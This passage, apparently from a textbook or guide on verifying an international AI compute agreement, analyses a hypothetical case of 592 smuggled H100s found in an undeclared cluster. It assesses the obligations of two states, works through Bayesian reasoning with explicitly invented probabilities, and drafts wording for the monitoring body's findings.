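**Obligation.** A warehouse with 592 H100s is a covered chip cluster, so B had to declare it and did. The clearest breach in the case is the May 30 register, which placed the servers in B although the landlord's log shows that they had been in C since March 31. The transfer clauses are less useful against B, because it could not give notice of a sale that its distributor had concealed, and on the narrow reading of VI(4) it sold nothing itself.

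**Attribution.** The distributor is a private company. B owns no shares in it, gave it no public powers and sent it no instructions, so the sale is not B's act.

**Failure to prevent.** B licenses its dealers, punishes unapproved transfers as crimes and counts each dealer's stock once a year, and nobody had warned it about this distributor. The analyst might ask why the manufacturer's checks had not caught the sale, and whether B had relied on them. In the Taiwanese case, AP reports, purchases of more than eight high-end servers required company staff to visit the customer. GZERO Media adds that local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell, often make these visits, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with the smugglers. A government that relied only on vendors' checks would have a weak defense, but B counted its dealers' stock itself.

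On these facts, B's measures against diversion were reasonable. Customs could perhaps have done more, since moving 74 servers takes forklifts and shipping containers, as it allegedly did in Taiwan. But the export papers described the cargo as used kitchen equipment, and a port handles many containers.

On May 30 an official copied the distributor's stock list into the register without sending anyone to the warehouse. The servers had already been gone for two months, so a visit that day would not have stopped the diversion, but it could have started the search ten days sooner.

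B replies within four days. It sends the customs declarations, admits that nobody checked the warehouse in May and arrests the distributor's director. Article VII provides for continuous verification at declared clusters, by resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras or other means, and B says the monitoring body never put a camera in this warehouse. If the analyst confirms this, she has to say so in her report. B still filed a false register, but the monitoring body had a chance to notice the missing servers before B did.

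### State C

**Obligation.** The cluster is 37 times the largest size that the draft exempts, so V(1) applies. If the tenant is a private smuggler, C's compliance depends, under the more plausible reading of that clause, on whether C made adequate efforts. C's April 30 register was also wrong because it omitted the cluster. C could answer that it can't list a cluster it doesn't know about, so a cautious analyst would mention the error without basing the finding on it.

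**Attribution.** The tenant is a company with unknown owners. C's institute advertised for 600 H100s, but no record shows that it awarded a contract, and no delivery note connects it to these serial numbers. The trace alone is therefore not enough to attribute the purchase to C.

**Failure to prevent.** C has no law requiring owners to report a covered cluster, and its inspectors visit only declared sites. Scher and colleagues rate compulsory reporting, inspections, and interviews with people such as data center technicians as very useful for finding domestic clusters of both 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. They also expect governments to be monitoring every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents within 100 days of the agreement's start. C has had more than two years and still does not require reporting, the simplest of these measures.

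The analyst should not blame C for failing to notice the building's electricity use. At 700 watts each, 592 H100s draw about 0.4 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues don't count power monitoring as useful for clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer.

**Reply.** C neither acknowledged B's notice nor answered it in time, and it refused the challenge inspection. Each of these is a separate breach of the agreement, regardless of who owns the servers.

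### Did State C direct the purchase?

The refusal and the institute's tender both look bad, and the analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how much suspicion they justify. For each piece of evidence, she estimates how likely she would be to see it if her suspicion were true, and how likely if it were false. Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the result.

In 100 hypothetical cases where inspectors find smuggled servers with a private tenant, starting odds of 1 to 9 mean that the government directed the purchase in 10 and did not in 90. If governments that directed a purchase ignore 80 percent of formal notices and other governments ignore 50 percent, then 8 of the 10 and 45 of the 90 do not reply. Of these 53 silent governments, 8 directed the purchase, or about 15 percent. Multiplying the starting odds by 80/50, or 1.6, gives odds of 1.6 to 9, which is the same 15 percent.

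She can repeat this for each further piece of evidence. Every probability in the table is invented.

| Evidence | If C directed the purchase | If it did not | Ratio | Odds so far | Chance of state direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | – | – | 0.11 to 1 | 10% |
| C ignores the notice | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 0.18 to 1 | 15% |
| A public institute advertises for a matching number of H100s | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.53 to 1 | 35% |
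| C refuses the inspection | 80% | 20% | 4 | 2.13 to 1 | 68% |

The ratio for the tender is only 3 because public institutes buy such chips for their own reasons. It would be much higher if the tender named this distributor or this building.

The result of 68 percent is too high. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new, and C's silence adds very little to its refusal. A minister's decision not to cooperate would lead to both, so counting both counts that decision twice. The analyst should keep the refusal, which is the stronger evidence, and drop the silence. The odds are then 1/9 × 3 × 4, or 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57 percent.

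The ratio of 4 for the refusal may be too high as well. Officials who knew about the servers and did nothing would also want to keep inspectors out, and officials who were merely embarrassed might too. If such governments are common, a refusal is weaker evidence than that ratio implies.

A 57 percent probability means that an analyst who reported that C had directed the purchase would be wrong in more than four such cases out of ten. That probability may justify further investigation, but it is far too low to justify sanctions.

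### Why failure to prevent is easier to support

A government that directed the purchase plainly made no reasonable effort to stop it, so the 57 percent chance that C directed it also counts toward a failure to prevent. In the other 43 percent of cases, the analyst has to judge whether C's efforts fell short. C had no reporting law and never looked for undeclared sites, so suppose she puts the chance that its efforts fell short at 80 percent (an invented figure). The total probability of a failure to prevent is then 57 + 0.8 × 43, or about 91 percent.

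The starting odds are the least well-supported number in the calculation, because nobody has a record of 100 such cases. Changing the odds shows which conclusion depends on them.

| Starting odds (invented) | State direction | Failure to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 39% | 88% |
| 1 to 9 | 57% | 91% |
| 1 to 4 | 75% | 95% |

Two analysts who disagree about how often governments cheat would reach opposite conclusions about whether C directed the purchase, but they would agree that C probably failed to prevent it. Even someone certain that C had not directed the purchase would put the probability of that failure at 80 percent.

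The 80 percent figure is also a judgment, and C could dispute it, for example by showing that its police look for smuggled hardware in other ways or that its tax office audits every company that rents industrial space. But to do so, C would have to send the records it has withheld.

### Wording the findings

The finding on State B could read:

State B breached Article V(5) on May 30 by filing a register that listed 74 servers in a warehouse they had left by March 31. State B's measures against unapproved sales were reasonable. The monitoring body found no evidence that State B's officials took part in the diversion or knew of it.

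And on State C:

From March 31 to June 9, an undeclared cluster of 592 H100s was in State C, which had no law requiring owners to report such clusters and did not search for them. State C therefore failed to make the efforts Articles V(1) and V(2) require, and breached Article X by refusing an inspection. The evidence does not establish that State C directed the purchase or knew of the servers.

In response to these findings, B can start checking its dealers' warehouses before it files, and C can pass a reporting law and open the building. The last sentence on C should prevent the kind of misreading that happened with the Yemen panel's finding. It also avoids clearing C too early, while the building is still shut.

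The tender belongs in the body of the report as an open lead, with a copy of the notice and a list of the analyst's questions to the institute. The percentages should stay out of the findings because they rest on guesses, and a newspaper that printed "57 percent" would make the number look more reliable than it is. The analyst can put the calculation in an annex, where C's lawyers can replace her guesses with their own.

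### If State C had seized the servers

In a variant of this case, C's police seize the 74 servers on June 14, five days after the discovery, and invite the inspectors to count all 592 chips and copy the disks. The evidence would then still include the institute's tender, but not the silence or the refusal.

Suppose a government would do this in 10 percent of cases if it had directed the purchase and in 50 percent if it had not. Both numbers are invented. Their ratio is 0.2, so this evidence lowers the odds of state direction to 1/9 × 3 × 0.2, or 1 to 15. The chance of state direction falls from 57 percent to about 6 percent.

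The ratio would be much closer to 1 if C's police had let nobody count the servers.

The failure to prevent survives, though in a weaker form. C still had no reporting law, and the cluster still stood undeclared for 70 days. But a government that acts this fast may well have had better controls than its laws suggest, so suppose the analyst lowers her 80 percent to 60. With the 6 percent for state direction included, the total is about 63 percent, which is more likely than not but no longer firm. The finding could read:

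An undeclared cluster of 592 H100s was in State C from March 31 to June 9. State C had no law requiring owners to report such clusters, and to that extent it fell short of Article V(2). It seized all 74 servers within five days of being informed and opened them to inspectors. The monitoring body found no evidence that State C directed or tolerated the diversion.

The sensible response to this version is help with drafting a law, whereas the original version would justify at least extra monitoring. The finding on State B is the same in both versions, because its register was wrong on May 30 regardless of what State C did in June.

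The copied disks might still show that the tenant trained a prohibited model. At the pace reported in *Olmo 3*, the tenant had time to finish the run before the police arrived. If it did, C's police would have recovered the chips but not necessarily the only copy of the model, because somebody could have sent its files abroad over the internet. The monitoring body would then have to start a second trace, for a model that has no factory serial number.
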